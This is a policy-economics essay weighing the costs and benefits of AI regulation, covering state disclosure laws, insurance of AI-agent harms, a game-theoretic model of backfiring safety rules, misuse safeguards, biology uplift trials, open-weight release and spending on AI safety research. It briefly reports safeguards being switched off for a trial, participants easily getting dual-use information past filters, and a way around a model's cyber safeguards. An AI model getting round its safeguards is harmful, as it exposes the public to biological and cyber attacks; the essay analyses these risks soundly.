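Conflicting state rules are another common complaint. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)*, the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares them to the medieval tolls that slowed shipping on the Rhine. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) reports a warning from Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute that a patchwork of rules could disrupt innovation, but it gives no estimate of the damage. The cost depends on how much the rules differ. If adapting to each state's version costs a developer $1 million a year, adapting to all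 50 would cost $50 million a year, five times the basic compliance cost in the example. If every state accepts the same documents, the extra cost is close to zero.

So far the states are closer to the second case. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) considers the differences between those two laws meaningful but minor. A large developer could hardly avoid the three states anyway, since lawmakers estimate that those states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market.

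### Harms that insurers can price

Fraud, data breaches and faulty actions by AI agents usually leave a victim, a date and a bill. Insurers use such records to calculate the expected yearly loss:

Expected loss = incidents per year × average loss per incident

If 10,000 insured businesses make 200 claims a year averaging $50,000, the claims cost $10 million a year, or $1,000 per business. Each policy's limit caps the size of a claim. A government can use the same records to check whether a new rule works. If claims fell from 200 to 180, the apparent saving would be $1 million, but a change that small could easily be chance. A fall from 20,000 to 18,000 would be convincing evidence that the rule worked, if nothing else had changed.

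AI claims are not yet this easy to count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning existing cyber and liability policies that do not charge for it separately. An insurer can pay for a data breach under such a policy without recording whether an AI agent caused it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from some policies, so those losses no longer appear in their claims records.

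Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the report's remedies would help public analysts as much as insurers. They include a shared database of incidents, mandatory disclosure of severe ones and an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. A similar project in medicine, which pooled malpractice claims, helped to sharply reduce deaths. A state that wanted to price ordinary AI harms would need to collect reports of losses far smaller than $1 billion.

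Even good records would go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks an agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, by the time a claim has taken two years to settle, current agents can complete tasks 64 times as long as the agent in the claim could. The worst incidents have also become more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Insurers could partly make up for old data by testing a customer's agents before setting the premium, much as they can hire specialists to try to break into a customer's network. Such tests measure how often an agent fails but not how much each failure will cost.

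### When one fault causes many losses

Insurance depends on most customers not having losses at the same time. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a fault in one model could harm thousands of businesses at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total is $100 million. If the losses are independent, actual claims will fall between about $80 million and $120 million in 19 years out of 20. Now suppose 8,000 of the businesses are split equally between three model providers and lose money only when their provider's model fails. Each provider's model has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year. The other 2,000 businesses still have independent losses.

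| | Independent losses | Shared faults |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a typical year | About $100 million | About $20 million |
| Chance that a provider fails in a given year | Not applicable | 3 percent |
| Claims in a year when one provider fails | Not applicable | About $2.7 billion |

Shared faults don't change the expected loss, so they are a greater danger to an insurer, which must stay solvent in a bad year, than to a government comparing average costs and benefits. But they also distort the claims record that both use to estimate that loss. There is a 74 percent chance that no provider fails in ten years, and an analyst relying on claims from such a decade would put the expected loss at a fifth of its true value. The exposure in this example meets the test of having a ceiling, since the largest possible loss is $10 billion, but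 it fails the test of having a reliable record.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at a model provider until they can estimate those losses better. That may keep insurers solvent, but it leaves customers uninsured against the failures they are least able to prevent.

### What liability adds

Liability lets companies make part of the cost-benefit estimate themselves. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million a year on a fix that lowers the yearly chance of a $300 million failure by one percentage point. The fix would prevent an average of $3 million in losses a year, so a developer that would have to pay for the failure has a reason to adopt the fix. Courts and regulators don't need to know about the fix in advance, which is an advantage for ordinary harms because developers know more about their products than officials do.

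The incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A developer with $500 million in assets that risks causing a $10 billion loss would bear only 5 percent of it, and may skip precautions that are worth taking for society. The incentive also weakens if victims cannot show which company was at fault, or if insurance premiums don't reflect how careful a customer is. Under silent coverage, a business that tests its agents thoroughly pays the same premium as one that doesn't, and insurers can correct this only by asking customers about AI and charging for the risk.

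Several companies usually contribute to an AI product, so legislators and courts also have to decide which of them should be responsible. For example, a company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes may build it on a general-purpose model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The software company understands how clinics work, but cannot easily find faults in the underlying model.

### How a safety rule can reduce safety

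Putting the duty on the company closest to the customer seems reasonable, but it changes what the other company does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse this as a two-step game. A model maker first invests in safety, bringing the product to level s₀. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and raises safety to s₁. They share revenue that rises with the final level, and each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds:

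Model maker's profit = δ r s₁ − c₀ s₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ) r s₁ − c₁ (s₁ − s₀)²

Here δ is the model maker's share of revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine the two companies' costs. Before the game begins, a regulator may set a minimum safety level for one or both companies, with strict penalties.

Without a rule, each company adds safety until one more unit would cost it more than its share of the revenue from that unit. The model maker therefore adds δr ÷ 2c₀ and the specialist adds (1 − δ)r ÷ 2c₁. If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally, each adds 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.5.

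Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The model maker then knows that if it invests nothing, the specialist will have to pay the whole cost of reaching 0.49, and will stay in business because it still makes a tiny profit. So the model maker invests nothing. Its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, and the product's safety drops to 0.49.

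The equations give these results for other minimum levels, again with an equal split of revenue:

| Minimum safety level | Model maker invests | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
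| 0.50 for the model maker, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A very weak rule changes nothing, because the model maker earns more by continuing to invest. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety by up to a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, although the model maker contributes much less than it did without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum just below the unregulated level will reduce safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The range of harmful rules is narrower when the specialist receives a larger share.

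Rules for both companies can leave everyone better off. In the last row, each company's profit rises to 0.25. They could not reach this outcome by agreement alone, because the specialist would gain by cutting its contribution after the model maker had paid. The rule makes the specialist's promise to contribute credible, which may help explain why some developers ask for regulation.

A second version of the game lets the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 cases with different rules and revenue shares, and again found that some rules were harmful and some benefited both companies. In another example with three specialists, a rule that applied only to the specialists lowered safety in two of the three fields.

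The theorem depends on strong assumptions. In the model, safety earns revenue, but victims of fraud or cyberattacks are often not customers. The specialist in the model can also replace any safety that the model maker leaves out, but a real medical software company may be unable to repair a hidden flaw in the underlying AI model. It may buy from a competitor instead, which would give the model maker a reason to keep investing in safety. Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

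It does undermine the assumption that a safety rule can at worst achieve nothing. The incident-reporting rule in the earlier worked example had a robustly positive net benefit because it always prevented at least a quarter of the ordinary harm, which costs up to $2 billion a year. If the rule might instead increase that harm by 5 percent, the lowest net benefit is a loss of $160 million, from $100 million of extra harm and $60 million of costs. The possible loss is still limited, but the net benefit is no longer robustly positive.

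The three state laws do not fit the harmful case because they apply to model makers and mainly require disclosure, not a minimum level of safety. The theorem is more relevant to proposals that would regulate only the users of AI. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers should not have to do it alone. That is compatible with the model as long as developers keep duties of their own. A federal law would create the arrangement that can backfire if it stopped states from regulating how developers build AI, left them free to regulate its use, and did not replace the lost rules. The June draft avoids this by pairing its freeze on state laws with federal duties for developers, and both would expire after three years.

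### Whether the benefits exceed small costs

The example's disclosure and audit rules cost $60 million a year, so they would break even if they lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by six percentage points, or prevented about one such accident every 17 years. With two audits a year and $100 million of public spending, the cost rises to $172 million, and the rules would have to prevent about one every six years to break even. Neither rate is absurd, but nobody has measured whether disclosure or audits prevent accidents that often.

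Experts in one study favoured disclosure over audits. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US experts to assess 11 kinds of policy over three rounds in early 2025. The experts rated voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the two most promising, and mandatory audits as among the least. They judged how desirable and feasible each policy was, not how much harm it would prevent, and did so before any of the three states had acted. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that the Illinois law would require auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". It is much easier for an auditor to check whether a developer followed its own safety framework than to judge whether the framework is adequate.

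The benefits of disclosure can also exceed its costs without it directly preventing harm, if it improves later decisions. In *Regulating the Frontier*, a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which acting early could entrench ineffective policies and waiting could leave the public unprotected.

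Suppose officials are considering a further safety rule that would cost $500 million a year and is equally likely to prevent $800 million or $100 million of harm a year. The average benefit is $450 million, so without more information they should reject the rule. If incident reports revealed which figure was right, officials would adopt the rule only if it would prevent $800 million of harm, for a net gain of $300 million a year. There is a 50 percent chance of that, so the reports would be worth $150 million a year on average. Reports that might not reveal the answer would be worth proportionately less. If they cost $60 million a year, they would need at least a 40 percent chance of revealing it to justify their cost.

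The reports have no value in this calculation if officials would make the same decision whatever they contained. They also have little value if they omit the incidents that would settle the question, as California's may by excluding some near misses. The conclusion that disclosure has a low direct cost is robust, but whether its benefits exceed its costs depends on what developers have to report and whether anyone acts on it.

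A mistake would at least be cheap to correct if the rules did not delay releases. A state could repeal a useless reporting rule after losing some tens of millions of dollars a year. The June draft's transparency and audit rules would end automatically unless Congress renewed them. In the example, this would limit the direct cost of rules that didn't work to about $516 million over three years.

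## Safeguards against large-scale misuse

Safeguards against misuse cost more than disclosure rules, and they guard against much larger losses. They include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who is using a model, and security that stops thieves from copying it. There is less evidence about biological and cyber misuse than about ordinary harms, which leave plenty of records, but more than about a loss of human control, which has no precedent. Past pandemics and cyberattacks show roughly how large the losses can be, but nobody knows how much AI adds to the chance of another.

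### What past disasters cost

In October 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. Nearly half of that was lost output, and the rest was the value of lost life and health. About 1.2 million Americans eventually died, and at $10 million a life those deaths alone come to $12 trillion. An analyst can therefore use $10 trillion as the loss from a severe pandemic without assuming one worse than COVID-19. The loss could be higher, but a safeguard that pays for itself at $10 trillion also does so at any higher figure.

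Cyberattacks have cost much less. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a think tank's comment to the US Treasury, cites a White House estimate that all malicious cyber activity cost the US economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016, and adds that the costs have risen since.

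The cost of the worst possible cyberattack is harder to estimate. Graham Steele, then an assistant secretary of the Treasury, said there was little historical data on cyber incidents that spread through a whole system and cause catastrophic losses. AIUC, a company with a commercial interest in AI insurance, estimates that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage and that the wider fallout could reach trillions if insurers withdrew coverage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

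### Breaking even at one in 10,000

Suppose safeguards across the industry cost $1 billion a year, including the value of the legitimate research they block. They would break even if they cut the yearly probability of a $10 trillion pandemic by 0.01 percentage points, of a $100 billion cyberattack by 1 percentage point, or of another $10 billion attack like NotPetya by 10 percentage points.

Even without preventing a catastrophe, cyber safeguards would cover their cost if they prevented between 0.9 and 1.8 percent of the everyday losses in the White House estimate. That may still be difficult, because many attackers don't need a frontier model, but a government could look for the effect in insurance claims and police reports. Biological safeguards have almost no everyday harm to prevent, so the case for them depends on the one-in-10,000 figure for catastrophe.

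A survey gives some idea of how demanding that number is. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, and the middle half ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. The table shows how much of that risk the safeguards would have to remove.

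| Forecast | Chance in 2028 | Share to remove if the loss is $1 trillion | Share to remove if the loss is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.005 percent | More than all of it | More than all of it |
| Median | 0.3 percent | 33 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Upper quartile | 1 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |

At the median forecast, if the typical outbreak cost as much as COVID-19, safeguards that removed a thirtieth of the risk would be worth $1 billion a year. If it cost $1 trillion, the minimum in the forecasting question, they would have to remove a third of the risk to be worth as much. Safeguards can remove only the risk that AI adds, but the forecasts also cover laboratory accidents and attacks planned without AI.

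### What a laboratory trial measured

The best public evidence on that added risk is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy research. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

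The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95 percent interval for the success rate with AI ran from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. With success rates this low, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

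Other results suggested that AI helped somewhat. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they finished one task, keeping human cells alive, about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet people who used the models more did no better, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

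Computer-based tests show a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Answering questions requires no manual skill, which may explain much of the gap. The models in the experiment had safeguards, but 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses.

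A simple formula connects these results to the break-even figure:

Cut in probability = s × (R − 1) × p

Here p is the yearly probability that novices would cause a catastrophe without AI, R is the factor by which AI multiplies it, and s is the share of the added risk that safeguards remove. If safeguards remove half of the added risk and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the smallest p at which they break even is as follows.

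| Factor R | Where it comes from | Smallest p that justifies $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Low end of the pooled estimate in Hong and colleagues | None |
| 1.42 | Central pooled estimate in Hong and colleagues | One in 2,100 |
| 2.62 | High end of the pooled estimate in Hong and colleagues | One in 8,100 |
| 4.16 | Computer tasks in Zhang | One in 15,800 |

The trial therefore can't show whether the net benefit is positive or negative, even to someone who is sure of p. The formula also assumes that the risk of an attack rises in proportion to success in the laboratory, which the forecasters doubted. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the other group succeeded. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so the risk roughly doubled when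 the success rate was five times as high with AI as without it. If AI caused the whole increase of 0.4 percentage points, safeguards would have to remove only one-fortieth of it to break even at $10 trillion. But some of the increase may have other causes, because a world in which novices do that well probably has more capable experts too.

Most forecasters did not expect such a result soon. After learning what happened in 2025, they predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. Their earlier predictions had been far too high, with a median of 27 percent for the AI group. The new predictions could still be too low, and Parry and colleagues note that models have often improved on biology tests faster than forecasters expected.

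The trial can't settle how dangerous later models are. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case, because models, the tools around them and people's skill at using them all keep improving. The researchers also gave participants a working laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they did not test whether AI helps trained biologists. That gap may matter most, since an expert starts much closer to success.

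More trials would be cheap compared with the decision that depends on them. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than 0.2 percent of one year's spending on the safeguards in the example. The post proposes a new trial about every six months and says that the main obstacle is finding people to run them. Developers launched four new frontier models while this trial was under way, so the models in any trial will no longer be the newest when it ends. Filters also take months to build, so a developer that waits for a worrying result before starting could have a dangerous model and no working filter. This is a reason to spend some of the safeguard money before the evidence arrives.

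### Pricing attacks that have not happened

Trials can measure one step of an attack, but somebody still has to combine the steps into a probability and a loss. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a routine for doing this with invented disasters:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who acts, what the AI does and what follows.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely the story is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
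3. The underwriters also update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a revised expected loss.
5. It publishes the story and the new figures.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

Each story adds its yearly frequency times its average loss to the expected annual loss. If underwriters give a poisoning attack on a city's subway a frequency of one in 1,000 a year and a loss of $50 billion, it adds $50 million. An analyst who relies on past events, and has only a 20 percent chance of thinking of this attack, will on average leave out $40 million of that. Carpenter and colleagues prove that such omissions always make the analyst's estimate lower than the full process's estimate. This proof shows less than it seems to, because it takes the underwriters' figures as the standard of comparison.

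The writers and the underwriters work separately so that a frightening story can still receive a tiny probability. This prevents panic only if the underwriters are good at recognising exaggerated stories, a skill the paper assumes without explaining where it comes from. The stories must also describe different events. If underwriters read ten stories as versions of one attack and give each the probability of the whole attack, they will count that probability ten times.

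Two assumptions in the mathematics matter even more. One is that the average loss from each kind of event is finite, which excludes the fattest tails. The other is that errors in the damage estimates average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no reality check" on a disaster that has not happened. If the underwriters share a mistaken belief, further rounds will make the figure more precise without correcting the error.

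The US government already runs part of this routine for terrorism. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. As Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain, certain insurers must offer businesses coverage for terrorism and pay the first part of any claims. Above a threshold, the government pays most of the rest, and it may recover the money through surcharges on later premiums.

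The Treasury also sends insurers an invented attack scenario each year and asks what it would cost them. In the 2026 version, terrorists fly a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but the smallest insurers have had to answer since 2017, and at least 90 percent do. Running the entire program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. One modelled attack, on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

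A figure like that provides the loss estimate needed for break-even analysis. If the attack would cause $240 billion in losses, a $1 billion safeguard has to cut its yearly probability by one in 240 to break even. For AI, researchers could ask insurers to estimate the losses from an attack on hospitals or an engineered outbreak, then use those more specific estimates instead of the round $10 trillion borrowed from COVID-19.

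But in the exercise, insurers mainly estimate how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. Asking underwriters for the probability as well, as *Dark Speculation* proposes, would go beyond the precedent. Underwriters are careful with probabilities because they lose money when they get them wrong, but they need claims to learn whether their estimates were right. An underwriter who misprices car insurance will know within a year, but one who estimates the chance of an attack at one in 1,000 a year has a 96 percent chance of seeing no such attack in a 40-year career, even if the estimate is right, and would see much the same if the true figure were one in 5,000. The government's promise to pay the largest claims also weakens the incentive to be accurate, because premiums don't have to cover losses that the insurer will never bear.

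Carpenter and colleagues reply that insuring terrorism looked hopeless in 2001 and is now a thriving business. That shows a government guarantee can support a market, but it doesn't show that anyone has learned the probability of an attack. The same kind of program may not suit cyber risk. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies points out that the terrorism program addressed coverage that insurers had stopped selling, whereas cyber insurers still sell policies but fear many losses at once. EconoFact reports that insurers often lack the data to predict large losses from AI.

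The attack scenarios may be more useful than the monetary estimates attached to them. A good scenario identifies a step where somebody could have stopped the attack, such as a developer noticing a suspicious request or a laboratory refusing a customer. Researchers can then test that step, as they tested novices in the laboratory, and replace at least one guess with a measurement. Attackers can also read published scenarios, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that some may have to stay private.

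### Controls that lose their effect

An accurate estimate of a safeguard's benefit may soon become outdated. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, sets out a framework in which each actor compares a dangerous capability's value to them with the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has shown the capability is possible, copying it becomes cheaper as computers improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, even though their aims and the government's policy have not changed. Export controls on chips and rules for cloud computing raise the cost, which has the most effect on actors who were only just willing to pay.

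If the cost of copying a capability halves every year, a control that multiplies the cost by four delays each actor by two years, and one that multiplies it by 10 delays them by about 3.3 years. The delay grows with the logarithm of the increase in cost, so making controls stricter adds less and less delay.

A cost-benefit estimate should therefore cover several years. The table shows the example of a control that costs $1 billion a year and cuts the probability of a $10 trillion loss by four in 10,000 in its first year. The effect halves each year after that.

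| Year | Cut in probability | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 in 10,000 | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| 2 | 2 in 10,000 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Zero |
| 4 | 0.5 in 10,000 | $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| 5 | 0.25 in 10,000 | $0.25 billion | −$0.75 billion |

The control gains $2.75 billion over five years, but it would gain $4 billion if it ended after the second or third year. An analyst who treated the first year as typical would expect a five-year gain of $15 billion.

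Other defences become more valuable as the number of capable actors grows. If a screening system catches a fixed share of attacks, it prevents twice as many when there are twice as many attackers. Sytsma recommends using the delay that controls provide to build such defences. They should target the things an attacker needs besides AI, he argues, because those things may stay scarce after the models become common. He also favours enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors to watch increases.

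*Dark Speculation* and Sytsma's framework both look beyond the model to the later steps of an attack. An earlier proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), gives more weight to the model. It compares AI with nuclear weapons, where treaties keep the essential material away from terrorists, and recommends securing chips, research secrets and model weights in a similar way. The comparison is weakest on cost, because the cost of making AI falls much faster each year than the cost of making bomb material.

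### Releasing a model's weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who doubt that export controls can stop the spread of frontier AI, describe an example. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models because of a possible way around their cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not tell quickly enough which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models for everyone. If it had published the weights, no order could have recalled them, and anyone with a copy could have removed the filters.

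This difference determines whether testing after release is good enough. METR's proposal for a trial every six months applies only to models that a developer can still restrict, because a few months of slightly higher risk may be tolerable if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards.

Irreversibility can make waiting worthwhile even when a release looks beneficial on average. Suppose a developer sees a 20 percent chance that publishing its model's weights would raise the yearly probability of a $10 trillion loss by one in 10,000, and an 80 percent chance that it would do no harm. In the harmful case, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, or $10 billion over ten years. Averaged over both cases, the ten-year loss is $2 billion. If the developer has to decide once and for all, it should publish the weights as long as openness is worth more than $200 million a year to the researchers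 and companies that would use them.

Suppose that six months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and that the developer can meanwhile offer it safely on its own computers. Waiting gives up half a year of the benefits of openness if the model is harmless, and all the benefits of openness if it is dangerous, but avoids the whole $2 billion. The developer should then publish immediately only if openness is worth more than about $830 million a year. If openness is worth between $200 million and $830 million a year, publishing immediately has a positive net benefit, but waiting has a larger one.

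The size of this advantage depends on what the tests can detect. A trial as small as the one in 2025 might find no significant effect from a dangerous model, and outsiders may spend months building tools that make published weights more useful than they were in the test. Delay also helps less if another developer is about to publish something equivalent, because attackers would soon have the capability anyway.

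Sytsma's falling costs similarly shorten the period that matters. If others could reproduce the model in two years rather than ten, publishing it would add an average loss of $400 million rather than $2 billion, and the developer should publish at once if openness is worth more than $500 million a year. A regulator deciding whether to delay a release therefore needs to know how long competitors usually take to catch up. Regulators have a record to consult on this, unlike on the probability of a pandemic, because developers have published comparable models many times.

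## Public spending on safety research

Six months of testing will protect nobody if the testers cannot recognise a dangerous model. Governments can fund research on better tests and on keeping advanced systems under human control. Legislators cap the cost of this research when they set its budget, but there is no agreed upper limit on the benefit, which may include preventing a catastrophe.

Developers have reasons to spend too little on this research themselves. The economist Charles Jones compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each races because slowing down alone would not stop the others (reported in Gilson, 2026). A company that pays for a safety discovery also shares the benefit with everyone whose life it saves. Public funding has been small so far. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation offered $20 million in grants for AI safety research, which Shulman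 and Thornley call a promising step in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

### How much to spend, in one equation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) models extinction as one more cause of death. He had thought the question of how much to spend was "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", but the pandemic changed his mind, because Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. He grants that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. Jones wrote the paper at Stanford and has since taken leave to work at Anthropic, which does safety research and could gain or lose depending on how governments fund it.

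In his model, people divide their income y between consumption c and safety research x. At the end of one period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. People who survive have a remaining life worth V. They choose x to maximise:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) β V

Here u is the utility of consumption and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, one more dollar of research does exactly as much good as one more dollar of consumption:

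u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

Jones measures effectiveness, η, as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, so η = −δ′(x)x ÷ δ(x). Multiplying both sides of the condition by x and dividing by u′(c)c then gives:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

In the equation, s is the share of income spent on research, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Jones uses $10 million for the value of a life and $56,000 for yearly consumption per American, which makes v about 180. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent. Because the equation multiplies its inputs, an error in any of them changes the right-hand side by the same proportion.

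| Effectiveness | Risk | Spending relative to a year's consumption | Per American | US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 percent | 1.8 percent | $1,000 | $340 billion |
| 0.001 | 1 percent | 0.18 percent | $100 | $34 billion |
| 0.01 | 0.1 percent | 0.18 percent | $100 | $34 billion |
| 0.001 | 0.1 percent | 0.018 percent | $10 | $3.4 billion |

Each dollar figure is the product of effectiveness, risk and the $10 million value of a life, and covers the whole period before the danger arrives rather than one year. Jones suggests a 1 percent risk over two decades, so the first row amounts to about $17 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones says $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, is straightforward to justify. Spending that much every year for a decade would total about $1 trillion, three times the amount in the first row.

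Forecasters argue about the risk, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate how effectively safety research reduces it. Jones set effectiveness at 0.01 because that seemed to him a plausible minimum. At that value, doubling all spending on safety research would remove about 0.7 percent of the risk. No experiment has measured this effect, and the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

### The simulations, and a problem with their units

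Jones's full model replaces the single effectiveness number with two: the share of the risk that research could remove with unlimited spending, and the fraction of that removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a whole year's GDP on research. His baseline sets both at one half and assumes a 1 percent risk and a ten-year period. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. When he changes one input at a time, the best level of spending ranges from 5.9 percent of GDP, if research can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

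He then ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. The risk ranged from zero to 2 percent, the removable share of that risk from zero to 100 percent, and the fraction removed by spending a year's GDP from zero to 99 percent. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from five to 20 years.

| Case | Average best share of GDP | Runs where the best spending is zero | Runs where it is at least 1 percent |
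|---|---|---|---|
| Present generation only | 8.1 percent | 33.1 percent | 65.1 percent |
| One future generation added | 18.4 percent | 15.0 percent | 84.2 percent |
| Present generation only, risk up to 10 percent | 20.7 percent | 12.8 percent | 86.5 percent |

The best amount to spend is zero when the risk is small, when little of it can be removed, or when research is ineffective. A tenfold cut in the baseline risk therefore reduces the best spending to zero rather than to a tenth. The short equation can never give zero if effectiveness stays fixed, because a fixed η implies that the first dollars of research are enormously productive. In the full model the first dollar has only a limited effect, and if that effect is worth less than a dollar, the best spending is zero. Whether some spending is always worthwhile thus depends partly on how the effect of research changes with spending,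 which nobody has observed.

The share of runs with zero spending depends on the ranges Jones picked, so it should not be read as the probability that research is a waste of money. For example, sceptical forecasters' estimate of a 0.12 percent risk by 2100 implies about 0.016 percent per decade, which is in the lowest hundredth of his main range. Averaging the best budgets across runs also does not give the best budget under uncertainty. Suppose research is equally likely to be useless or to return $10 for every dollar, up to $100 billion of spending. The best budget is zero in the first case and $100 billion in the second, which averages to $50 billion. But a government that does not know which case it is in expects $5 back on every dollar, so it should spend the full $100 billion.

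A more serious problem is that the large percentages appear to come from a mismatch of units. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the spending. Similarly, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person for a reduction in risk worth $33,000. The model seems to measure research spending as a share of ten years' output but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes lives look ten times too valuable relative to the spending.

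Jones's own rule of thumb avoids the problem. It values removing a 1 percent risk at $100,000 per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year if the spending removes the entire risk. But in the baseline, research can remove at most half of the risk.

With both quantities in years, the first dollar of research in the baseline returns about 41 cents, so the best budget is zero. Counting one future generation triples the value of survival in Jones's calibration and raises the return to about $1.22. Gilson's January 2026 article still gives the average of slightly more than 8 percent, and a minimum of 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Spending that much would be justified only if the risk were higher, or the research more effective, than in Jones's baseline.

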